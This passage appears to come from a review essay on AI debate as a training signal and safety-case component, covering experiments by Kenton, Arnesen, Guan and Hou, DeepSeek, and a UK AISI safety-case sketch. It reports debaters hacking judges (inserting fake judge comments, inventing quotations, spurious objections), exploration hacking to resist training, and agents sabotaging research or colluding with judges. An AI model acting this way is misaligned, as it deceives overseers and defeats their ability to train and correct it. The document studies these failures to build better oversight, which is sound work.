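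The successes and failures are therefore little evidence for or against the theorems about structured debate. When Qwen3-4B summarises an argument it should have checked, for example, we don't know whether it could have answered the single narrow question it would have been asked in doubly-efficient debate. The programming tasks would be a good way to test this, because Bob could dispute one step in Alice's trace of a program and the experimenters could run the code to check the judge's ruling.

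## Does training to win debates reward truth or persuasion?

A debate can help a judge decide and still be a poor way to train a model. It helps the judge if judges are right more often with the debate than without it, but it works as a training signal only if true answers earn more reward than false ones. Training also changes what the judge sees, because a model rewarded for a trick will use that trick more often.

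### How an accurate judge can teach wrong answers

Suppose a judge decides 100 debates about pull requests. Eighty are about ordinary bugs, and the judge always picks the correct side. The other twenty are about whether the code still works when two people use it at once. In all twenty it doesn't, but the judge thinks that code that passes its tests must be safe, and sides with whoever says so. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time. If the judge would be right 60 per cent of the time without the debates, debate is a useful decision aid.

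Suppose we train Alice on the verdicts. At first she gives the true answer to nine in ten questions of either kind, and Bob always defends the opposite answer.

| Questions | True answers before training | Debates won before | True answers after training | Debates won after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 on ordinary bugs | 72 | 72 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 on simultaneous use | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| All 100 | 90 | 74 | 80 | 100 |

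Alice wins more debates but gives fewer true answers. She can do this because she can easily recognise the questions on simultaneous use. If the judge's mistakes instead fell on a random fifth of all debates, a true answer to any question would win 80 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent, so training would push Alice towards the truth on every question. The judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether true answers win more often than false ones within each kind of question that Alice can recognise.

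Training can favour bluffing even when the judge accepts every true answer, because the model may fail to find the true answer. Suppose Alice's honest attempts at a hard problem are correct 30 per cent of the time, and the judge also accepts 20 per cent of her honest mistakes. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 on average. Alice does better by bluffing if the judge accepts half of her confident bluffs. But if Bob's criticism cuts the acceptance rate for both honest mistakes and bluffs to 10 per cent, an honest attempt earns 0.37 on average and a bluff earns 0.10.

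Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models without an opponent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou suppressed the trained models' reasoning, so honest attempts rarely succeeded. The judge's approval rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. Making the judge commit to its own answer first reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72 per cent to about 1 per cent. This remedy takes fewer resources than debate, but it needs a judge that can solve the problem.

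### The argument over winning

The case for debate starts from the 2018 claim that a false story has to fit every fact the opponent might raise. Competition may also cancel out tricks that work equally well for true and false claims. If bold type makes any claim more convincing, a single adviser gains by using it, but when two debaters both use it, neither gains an advantage and the judge decides on the evidence. An opponent trained alongside a debater can also learn to expose whichever trick is currently working. In their post on debate training, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. In debate, the opponent is supposed to prevent it.

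The objection is that the debaters' tricks don't always cancel out. In many protocols Bob speaks after Alice, so he can tailor his criticism to her answer, whereas her answer has to withstand anything he might say. The judge may trust longer or more confident speeches, which one debater may have more opportunity to give. Bob may also miss a flaw in Alice's answer, or find one that the judge can't understand. If Bob earns reward whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, he has a reason to attack correct answers too.

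Kenton and colleagues accept that last point. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They use only Alice's first answer in deployment, so Bob may lie as long as training makes that answer correct and honest. This is reasonable if Bob's attacks defeat false answers more often than true ones. If he learns to defeat both equally often, Alice can no longer learn from the verdicts which is better.

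They mainly hope to prevent a side effect of faulty rewards. A coding model rewarded for editing the tests may learn a general habit of cheating, and debate could help the judge catch the first cases. This is also why they prefer debate in training to debate between finished systems. Systems that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, while training can start with models that aren't yet inclined to.

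### Telling truth from persuasion

To separate the two effects, experimenters need questions with known answers that play no part in the reward. As training continues, they can then compare three quantities: how often Alice wins, how often her answers are correct, and how well the judge separates correct from incorrect answers. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for the third. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

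MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of incorrect answers it accepts, TN is the number of incorrect answers it rejects, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects.

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 65 of them and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so the MCC is 0.63. Later, the judge accepts all 70 correct solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. Alice has become more persuasive, which has raised her average reward from 0.75 to 0.95, but she is no more accurate, and the MCC has fallen to 0.35.

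Experimenters should also calculate these figures for each kind of question, since an average can hide a group like the twenty above. They can also show the arguments to a judge who took no part in training. Good evidence should convince the new judge too, while a trick that exploits one judge's quirks often won't.

### Training on hidden stories

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael applied several of these tests in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human verdicts. Before that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although consultants defended the wrong answer in half the cases.

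At each turn in training, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. Separately, they trained a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent.

On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters who had only imitated earlier transcripts. Training the consultant made it more persuasive but didn't improve the judge's accuracy. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, while the consultant quoted 70 per cent fewer, though the consultant's change was barely significant. The debaters' win rates with this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with a second judge, GPT-4o. For consultants the correlation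 was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultant had learned tricks specific to its judge.

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from letting the judge read both sides. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant, 75 per cent with two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77 per cent with a debate. One-turn debates, which leave no room for refutation, worked as well as two-turn ones. The debaters had apparently learned to show better evidence, but there is little sign that they helped the judge by exposing each other's errors.

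The experiment also can't show whether debate makes a model's own answers more truthful, because the researchers assigned the sides, and a debater given a false answer had to defend it as well as possible. The study shows that training debaters to win doesn't necessarily confuse a judge. That is encouraging for debate as a decision aid, but it is only indirect evidence about the 2018 proposal.

### Training on mathematics

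Kenton and colleagues came closer to that proposal in August 2026 by letting Alice choose her answer. Without an opponent, accuracy peaked and then fell, as described earlier. In the debate version, Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises her solution with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. For comparison, they trained a model directly on the correct answers.

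| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the first and last rows. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more important because developers often can't tell when to stop training. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer too.

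However, debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

Much of the difference came from what the models learned. Without an opponent, Alice began inserting comments written as if by the judge or Bob. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of Alice's solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debates, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but didn't cheat in the same way late in training.

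Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to beat old strategies. They paired each debater with slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both debaters improved early on, then levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training, with no clear cycling.

### What Bob learned

Bob's behaviour is less reassuring. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. One set of instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely confirmed them, whichever instructions he had, because doing so earned him less reward.

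In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms until he won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. A word limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error, and a developer would have to choose the limit without seeing Alice's accuracy. A developer could easily notice a critic who wins every debate, whatever the task, but a critic who misleads the judge in only one kind of debate would be much harder to spot.

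Bob became bolder when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. When Alice could reply, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge was with one criticism, although her replies included words in capital letters and accusations of her own.

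According to Kenton and colleagues, a concurrent study by Wells and others found similarly mixed results. Training against a weaker judge made the solutions more accurate, but the critic also learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's team thinks the researchers had to weaken the starting model by restricting its reasoning because it had already largely mastered the problems. Both studies show that Alice can become more truthful while the debate becomes less so. This is tolerable if developers keep only her answer, but it makes the transcript a bad guide to why the answer is right.

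Kenton and colleagues tested whether a better reward could make Bob honest as well, using the correct answers and a fixed set of Alice's solutions. When they rewarded Bob for saying whether a solution was correct, he learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. Bob could tell which solutions were wrong, so the difficulty was in persuading a stubborn or erratic judge.

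When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower, but the incentives still raised it to a similar peak because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to change than one following an instruction.

It is less clear that Bob, the critic, has to train at all. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, so they consider it essential to train both debaters. But they cite an experiment by Gould and others that imitated training by generating several arguments and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic added little. The two results may be compatible, because selecting among existing arguments can't produce the new strategies,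 good or bad, that can emerge from training. If a fixed critic is enough on some tasks, developers could avoid much of the judge hacking by leaving Bob untrained.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

All of these experiments used free-form arguments. Guan and Hou instead tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks a claim into parts and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. They started both debaters from a one-billion-parameter Llama model and used questions about long stories. More capable models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the human judge.

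Bob trained after every round to reduce the squared difference between his probabilities and the judge's answers. Alice trained after every fifth round, for rewards that encouraged her to find his errors and to reach correct final answers. Each of the theory's main assumptions failed:

| What the theory needs | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| Bob gives accurate probabilities | His errors fluctuated without steady improvement, and his accuracy stayed around 60% |
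| Alice's subclaims support her claim robustly | The subclaims drifted away from the claim |
| Each debater adapts to the other | Alice's behaviour barely changed, and her reward stayed near or below zero |
| The judge answers final questions reliably | Rewards had only a weak connection with correctness |

These failures made each other worse. Incoherent subclaims are hard to judge, so the judge's answers were noisy. Bob learned little from them, which left Alice with no clear error to exploit. In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter model, Bob's probabilities stayed close to 50 per cent even though he could see the story.

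Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their claim that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. They list small models, short debates and weak supervision of the subclaims among the likely reasons for the lack of learning. Alice received only about twenty updates in a run of 100 rounds. A version with eight billion parameters did no better, but it trained for only 120 rounds, which took four days. Debater behaviour also hardly changed, which doesn't fit their claim that the debaters settled on degenerate strategies.

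The set-up also differed from the theory. Bob's reward depended on his accuracy rather than on Alice's losses, and the judge supplied answers for intermediate subclaims, which the protocol is supposed to make unnecessary. The experiment still shows that a reward with good properties at equilibrium may give weak players nothing to learn from. It provides little evidence about models that can already break an argument into sensible parts. Guan and Hou also never tested whether the protocol withstands obfuscated arguments. They suggest first checking that the judge is consistent, then training Bob alone on clean subclaims, and then letting Alice and Bob compete.

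### Critics of critics for proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to debate in large-scale training, a DeepSeek system that learns to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. One model, the generator, writes a proof, and another, the verifier, lists the proof's flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1.

Human experts first scored a sample of proofs. If an expert gave a proof the score s and the verifier predicted s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. A verifier could therefore earn the full reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if it invented the flaw. To prevent this, the researchers trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented flaw could earn nothing. The average rating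 of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier supplied these ratings.

The generator also had to assess its own proof. The quality of this self-assessment made up 24 per cent of the generator's reward, and the proof's score made up the other 76 per cent. A generator with a worthless proof could therefore receive up to 0.24 if its self-assessment identified the flaws, but it received nothing if it rated the proof perfect. Without this training, the generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

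As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The system then produced many reports on each proof and had the meta-verifier check the flaws they listed. It gave each proof the lowest score supported by enough confirmed reports, or full marks if no report found a real flaw. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic scores entirely replaced human ones, and Shao and colleagues say that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment. Using a lot of computation per problem, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert graders.

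Li and colleagues call this method "debate-like", but its incentives are different. In a zero-sum debate, Bob is rewarded for any objection the judge believes, including a false one. DeepSeek's verifier gains nothing when the generator fails and loses reward if it invents a flaw. This fits the view of Lechner and colleagues that training with cooperating agents is promising and underexplored. The method avoids the bluffing that Kenton and colleagues saw in Bob, but it needs expert scores to begin training, and debate is meant for questions that experts can't score reliably. The generator could also learn to exploit the verifier, since no opponent argues against its proofs. To guard against this, DeepSeek retrains the verifier on the generator's hardest new proofs, whereas Kenton and colleagues kept their judge fixed.

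Neither approach involves a reported use of debate in a commercial product. Kenton and colleagues present their runs as research and name no deployed model that Google trained this way. In October 2026, Li and colleagues cited DeepSeek's proof system as their only example of debate-like methods in large-scale training.

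## Can debate settle questions that have no checkable answer?

The researchers who trained debaters on mathematics had the correct answers, so they could see when the judge went wrong. Supervisors will also want help with questions that have no answer key, such as whether it is fair to give a scarce drug to the youngest patients first, whether a company should enter a new market this year or wait, and whether a research plan is promising enough to fund.

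Later events provide better evidence on some of these questions than on others. If someone funds the research plan, the results will be some evidence of whether it was promising, although a good plan can fail through bad luck. A company that enters the market never learns what would have happened if it had waited. Nothing that happens later will show whether the rule for the drug was fair.

Li and colleagues think many tasks are inherently subjective or vague, so people have to check the results. Irving and colleagues had such tasks in mind from the start, such as deciding whether to interview a job applicant. But they conceded that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it works for complex moral questions, where arguments may not shift a judge's mistaken moral feelings.

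### What would the honest side be defending?

When a question has a known answer, the honest side wins if the judge picks that answer. When there is no known answer, defining the judge's verdict as correct would mean that no debate could ever go wrong, and a debater who won by frightening the judge would count as honest.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell use a more demanding standard in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The correct answer is the one the judge would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and help noticing and avoiding their own biases, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The honest debater therefore defends the answer the judge would reach after hearing every good argument. By this standard, judges can be wrong about what they value. For example, a manager who rejects an applicant because of an unusual name, and would be ashamed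 to find this out, has given the wrong answer.

Irving and Askell admit that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people. One reason for doubt is that the order of the arguments could affect the judge's conclusion. A judge who first hears about one dying patient may find later statistics about thousands of others impersonal, while a judge who hears the statistics first may see the patient as one case among many. If the two judges still disagree after long reflection, the honest debater has no single answer to defend.

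Different judges may also reach different conclusions regardless of the order. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements between people and between cultures to persist no matter how much people reflect. They add that some answers are correct only locally. In a trust game, where one player gives money to another and hopes to get some back, returning at least half may be right in one community but not in another.

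Letting the judges talk may hide such disagreements without resolving them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of model judges read a debate and then discussed it. The researchers had instructed some judges to hold true beliefs about the topic and others false ones. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 17 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 9 per cent. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, they gave up a correct answer 11 per cent of the time and a wrong one 28 per cent. People did better by voting separately, and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. These questions had known answers, but on a question about fairness, nobody could tell whether a panel had found a view its members shared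 or the minority had given in.

Arguments can also change what a judge cares about. Someone who listens to arguments about assisted dying for a year may end up putting more or less weight on suffering, and it isn't obvious that their later self should decide for their earlier one. Debaters can cause such a change without lying. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the framing of true evidence can affect how a judge interprets it and what the judge decides afterwards.

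Irving and Askell reply that an aligned system doesn't have to answer every question. If it recognises that a question depends on a disagreement between people, it can look for an action that is reasonable either way or hand the question back for more deliberation. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, but not always, as when a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other.

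### A finding that is useful and dangerous

Suppose a researcher discovers a security flaw in a library that thousands of programs use. If she publishes it today, organisations can protect themselves by switching off one feature, but attackers will learn about the flaw too. A fix will be ready in 90 days. Alice argues for publishing today, and Bob argues for waiting.

| Point in dispute | What could settle it |
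|---|---|
| Does switching off the feature stop the attack? | A test that the judge can run |
| Do attackers already know about the flaw? | Server logs, though they may be incomplete |
| Who can't switch the feature off? | A survey of users |
| Will the repair really take 90 days? | The record of earlier repairs, and eventually the calendar |
| How much worse is a break-in at a hospital than at a small firm? | The judge's values |
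| May the researcher put hospitals at risk without asking them? | The judge's values |

Debate can narrow the first four disputes to something the judge can check, or at least estimate. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that publishing today would prevent break-ins at 300 small firms but cause break-ins at 20 hospitals that can't work without the feature. Publishing is then the better choice only if a break-in at a hospital is less than 15 times as bad as one at a firm. The judge can't learn what that ratio should be from a test or server log.

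The debate has still helped, because the judge now knows which comparison the decision depends on. The debaters can also argue about that comparison. Alice might point out that the judge accepted a similar risk to hospitals last month. That would show an inconsistency, but the judge could fix it by changing either decision.

One of the debaters may find a way around the conflict. For example, the researcher could warn the hospitals privately, give them two weeks to prepare, and then publish. If this protects nearly everyone, judges who set the ratio at 10 and at 20 will both prefer it. Debate encourages debaters to look for such options, since whoever opens with a worse one can lose to it. When there is no such option, the judge has to weigh the firms against the hospitals. Doing nothing means waiting, which is Bob's side of the debate and leaves the 300 firms exposed, so it isn't a neutral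 fallback.

The structured protocols have this problem too. A debate could end with the subclaim "A break-in at a hospital is more than 15 times as bad", and the theorems would assume the judge's answer is true. In the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice would have to say what share of people agree with the subclaim. That is a fact about opinion, so she can report it honestly even if most people are wrong.

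### Studying the judges

Debate can bring judges closer to their considered views only if people meet certain conditions, such as being willing to correct a bias they notice in themselves. Irving and Askell argue that machine learning experiments alone can't show whether people meet these conditions, so they called on social scientists to run debates with people as both debaters and the judge.

One proposal is for two experts to debate a question in their field before a layperson, with one of them lying. The answer the experts agree on counts as correct, even if nobody has proved it. Researchers at OpenAI tried this informally with two unproven questions in theoretical computer science. The first was whether random choices help computers solve more problems quickly. The layperson sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed.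 In the second debate, about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several people who read only the transcript all identified the honest debater. Two debates are too few to show how often judges succeed, but the first shows how an honest expert can lose without any clever lying by the opponent.

Another proposal tests debate on questions whose answers are only partly known. Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving otherwise identical ones either white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and the name affected how often employers replied. Irving and Askell suggest asking judges to assess such résumés with and without a short debate. Nobody knows which applicants an employer should call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so debate would reduce one kind of error if it narrowed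 the gap between how often judges would call the two groups. However, the judges would know they were in an experiment and might hide a bias that employers show in practice.

Irving and Askell also hope to find or train unusually good judges, whom they compare to the "superforecasters" in Philip Tetlock's research, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. But experimenters can identify good judges only on questions with known answers, and would then have to assume that the same people are good at judging questions of value. Irving and Askell list this kind of transfer among the things social scientists need to test, and say that without such transfer we should have little confidence in the method on new questions.

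In all these experiments, as in the cat-or-dog game, an honest debater may win only because the opponent is a poor or reluctant liar, which a trained AI system might not be.

### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on people who were likely to be biased. The researchers chose 68 judges from 650 people in the United States. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks.

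GPT-4o played both the debaters and the lone adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The models could cite reliable and unreliable web sources, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. The table shows how often judges were right in 448 debates and 448 consultancies (sessions with the lone adviser).

| Judges | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
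| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Its main advantage over consultancy was that it misled fewer people. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 per cent of debates and 23 per cent of consultancies.

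Debate did less well in other respects. Among sceptics, its final lead of 4.7 points over consultancy wasn't statistically significant. Judges who started out wrong and very confident changed to the right answer after 33 per cent of debates and 42 per cent of consultancies, but that difference wasn't significant either. Judges also remained overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always reporting 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25.

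The comparison is also flawed because the debate judges were a selected group with practice at the task. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges started only about two points higher, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole ten-point lead, but they may have been better at using arguments.

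The claims also may not have challenged the judges' beliefs much. Sceptics started only two to four points below mainstream judges, so their general views had little effect on their answers. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with model judges. About four fifths of those claims were true, so a judge who always said "true" would have looked accurate.

All of these claims have known answers, so the study is about bias rather than values. A sceptic and a mainstream judge could agree that surgical masks work better than cloth ones and still disagree about whether schools should require masks.

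### Debates about moral dilemmas

Few experiments have used questions that really lack an answer, and published tests on policy choices or forecasts seem to be even rarer. One exception, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), used 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with some matters of opinion such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models debated one another, and the only judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

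The researchers first asked each debater for its own view and kept only questions on which the models' answers stayed the same after rewording. They then described a judge with the opposite outlook and asked the debater which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side this judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched without a description. The researchers had told the real judge to be objective, so the experiment shows how debaters try to please a judge but doesn't test whether doing so works.

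When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker in almost every pairing of models. This is a problem for the idea that a debate reveals what the judge would think after hearing every good argument, because speaking last shouldn't make an argument better.

The judge usually chose the same side of a dilemma whoever was arguing. Agreement averaged 86 per cent in debates with turns, 85 per cent in simultaneous debates and 78 per cent in consultancies. We would expect this stability if good arguments led the judge to a considered view, but also if the judge had made up its mind beforehand. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, and they recommend that future work measure those beliefs before the debate.

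Debaters won more often when they defended their own view, which the researchers take as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. I find this unconvincing because the debaters and the judge are language models trained in similar ways, so they probably share many moral views. A debater defending its own view may have been telling the judge what the judge already believed. When GPT-5 compared single arguments without being told the models' views, it rated arguments that went against the beliefs of the model making them as clearer and more relevant.

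Forecasts would allow a cleaner test. Alice and Bob could debate whether the library's repair will be ready within 90 days, and the judge could state a probability before and after hearing them. Nobody would know the answer during the debate, but experimenters could score both probabilities after 90 days. They could test debates about research plans the same way, by waiting for the results. They would learn whether debate improves judgment under uncertainty, which is a large part of choosing a strategy. However, they still couldn't score the judge's view of how much a hospital matters compared with a small firm.

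## Could debate support the case that an AI system is safe?

A developer that has trained a model through debate must still decide whether the model is safe to use, and may have to convince others. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts from one broad claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It also addresses defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

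*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute in May 2025, describes how debate could support an argument that an AI system is safe. By then Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems above certain levels of capability, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. The paper is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety case with current techniques.

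### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

The sketch concerns an AI system that is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside the company that built it. The company wants to use the system's results, including those about safety, but the system might sabotage the work by faking data or hiding bugs.

One copy of the system, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, such as how a program that operates a computer should store its context. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy answers their questions but can't run code. This copy needs a separate safety case because it could mislead or manipulate the people it talks to.

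For the agent, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The sketch counts an answer as honest if it is correct, so it doesn't distinguish a lie from an innocent mistake.

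### Has the agent learned to play well?

The developer can easily see when reward has stopped rising, but this also happens when both debaters are stuck with mediocre strategies. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a proof that debaters of realistic size can reach the equilibrium, along with reasons to think training will find it. The proof for prover-estimator debate appeared a month later, though it allows Bob to be enormous. Buhl and colleagues also point out that computers can quickly find equilibria in leader-and-follower games small enough to write out as a table. They call this weak evidence that training will find the equilibrium in debate, because debate between language models isn't such a game.

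Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose Bob knows an objection that exposes one way of faking data and would raise his win rate from 40 to 90 per cent. If he uses it in only one debate in a million, there is a 90 per cent chance that it never comes up in 100,000 training debates. His win rate then stays near 40 per cent, and training looks finished. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models they had deliberately taught to hold back could resist training on chosen tasks. This shows that the problem is possible in practice, but not that a model would start doing it by itself.

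The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that training would have found a better strategy if the model had one, even if the model was avoiding it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to provide such a guarantee, but they suggest several places to start:

- A weaker model that the developer trusts writes many objections, and the developer keeps the best one. If it works better than Bob's, Bob is giving up reward.
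- The developer stops training Alice and keeps training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.
- Researchers study the model's internal structure to find out whether some missing training example would have an unusually large effect on its reward.

The first test can't rule out exploration hacking, because the trusted model may not know the best objection either. The second test works only if Bob is trying, but Bob may be a copy of the same model with the same incentive to withhold objections.

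With a guarantee of this kind, the developer would only have to measure missed reward, not define scheming or determine the model's goals. But a critic commenting on the version that UK AISI posted on a forum argued that this moves most of the alignment problem into exploration. Suppose the model has learned a password that the judge could check but nobody could guess. A complete guarantee would have to make the model reveal it, and trying outputs at random would almost never produce it. The critic thought a full solution would be nearly as hard as eliciting all of an AI system's knowledge.

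This is a strong objection to a guarantee that covers every possible model. The sketch needs a guarantee only for a system slightly more capable than people, and the critic agreed that some cases at some levels of ability seem manageable. But researchers are a long way from the theory they would need, according to *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk by Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch.

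### Does playing well mean being right?

Nobody can check all of the agent's answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with a hypothetical procedure in which a judge rules on every branch of the tree of arguments. This procedure would take far too much work to run. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure, and that the procedure's answers are nearly always true.

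The theorems about prover-estimator debate and sensitivity-based debate support the first part, as long as the arguments are robust. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that typical research questions meet this condition.

The second part has less support. Like Irving's weather forecaster, an experienced researcher may know that a project is promising without being able to spell out the steps. Debaters can also shift the meaning of a word between subclaims, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination guards against this, but Buhl and colleagues say prover-estimator debate doesn't. They hope someone can combine the two.

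The judge is the weakest point. The developer needs evidence that people make few systematic errors on the questions they judge, and that the model standing in for them copies their judgment faithfully. Trials in mathematics could measure how often people make such errors, but the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. The judge model won't copy human judgment faithfully if it is scheming, perhaps together with the agent. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, and they don't know how low the error rate would have to be. In the experiments described earlier, human judges were right after 58 to 88 per cent of debates, which is far too low for a safety case, though those debates were free-form.

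Another commenter worried that AI research would raise questions unlike any the judges had considered before, and that people need a long time to think about such questions. A member of the AISI team replied that even before anyone had a better theory than Newton's, physicists could say at what speeds and scales they had tested it. Debaters might similarly show that the judges don't yet understand enough to settle a question, and the system could then decline to answer. That would make the system safer but less useful, which a company racing against others might not accept.

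### Does honesty last?

An agent that was honest in training may behave differently when it faces new kinds of questions or concludes that nobody is testing it. The sketch therefore proposes continued training, in which debates assess everything the agent does in the datacentre and the developer regularly updates the model with the same reward as before.

This works only in a low-stakes setting, which Paul Christiano defined as one where a few decisions can do only a little damage. The most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions between updates, has to be small compared with everything at stake. If a bad decision wastes at most $1,000 of computing time and the developer updates the model every 500 decisions, at most $500,000 is at risk between updates. But if a single decision could release a copy of the model onto the internet, the next update would come too late.

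Over T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system would be at most a fixed multiple of

D × (k√T + ε′T),

where ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The first term covers the time the model needs to adapt. It only doubles when the number of decisions quadruples, so the loss per decision shrinks. The second term grows in proportion to T, because more training with the same judge doesn't remove errors that the judge can't see.

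The developer would need to show that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model. The theory behind the formula is also incomplete because, according to the non-profit research organisation Resolution, proofs that training converges to safe behaviour exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. The agent might also interfere with the updates, which happen in the datacentre where it works.

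### How many errors are too many?

Buhl and colleagues don't know which errors debate would miss, so they assume the worst about all of them. The developer estimates how many bad actions the agent would need to take to sabotage a paper, then shows that the agent can't take that many in one run.

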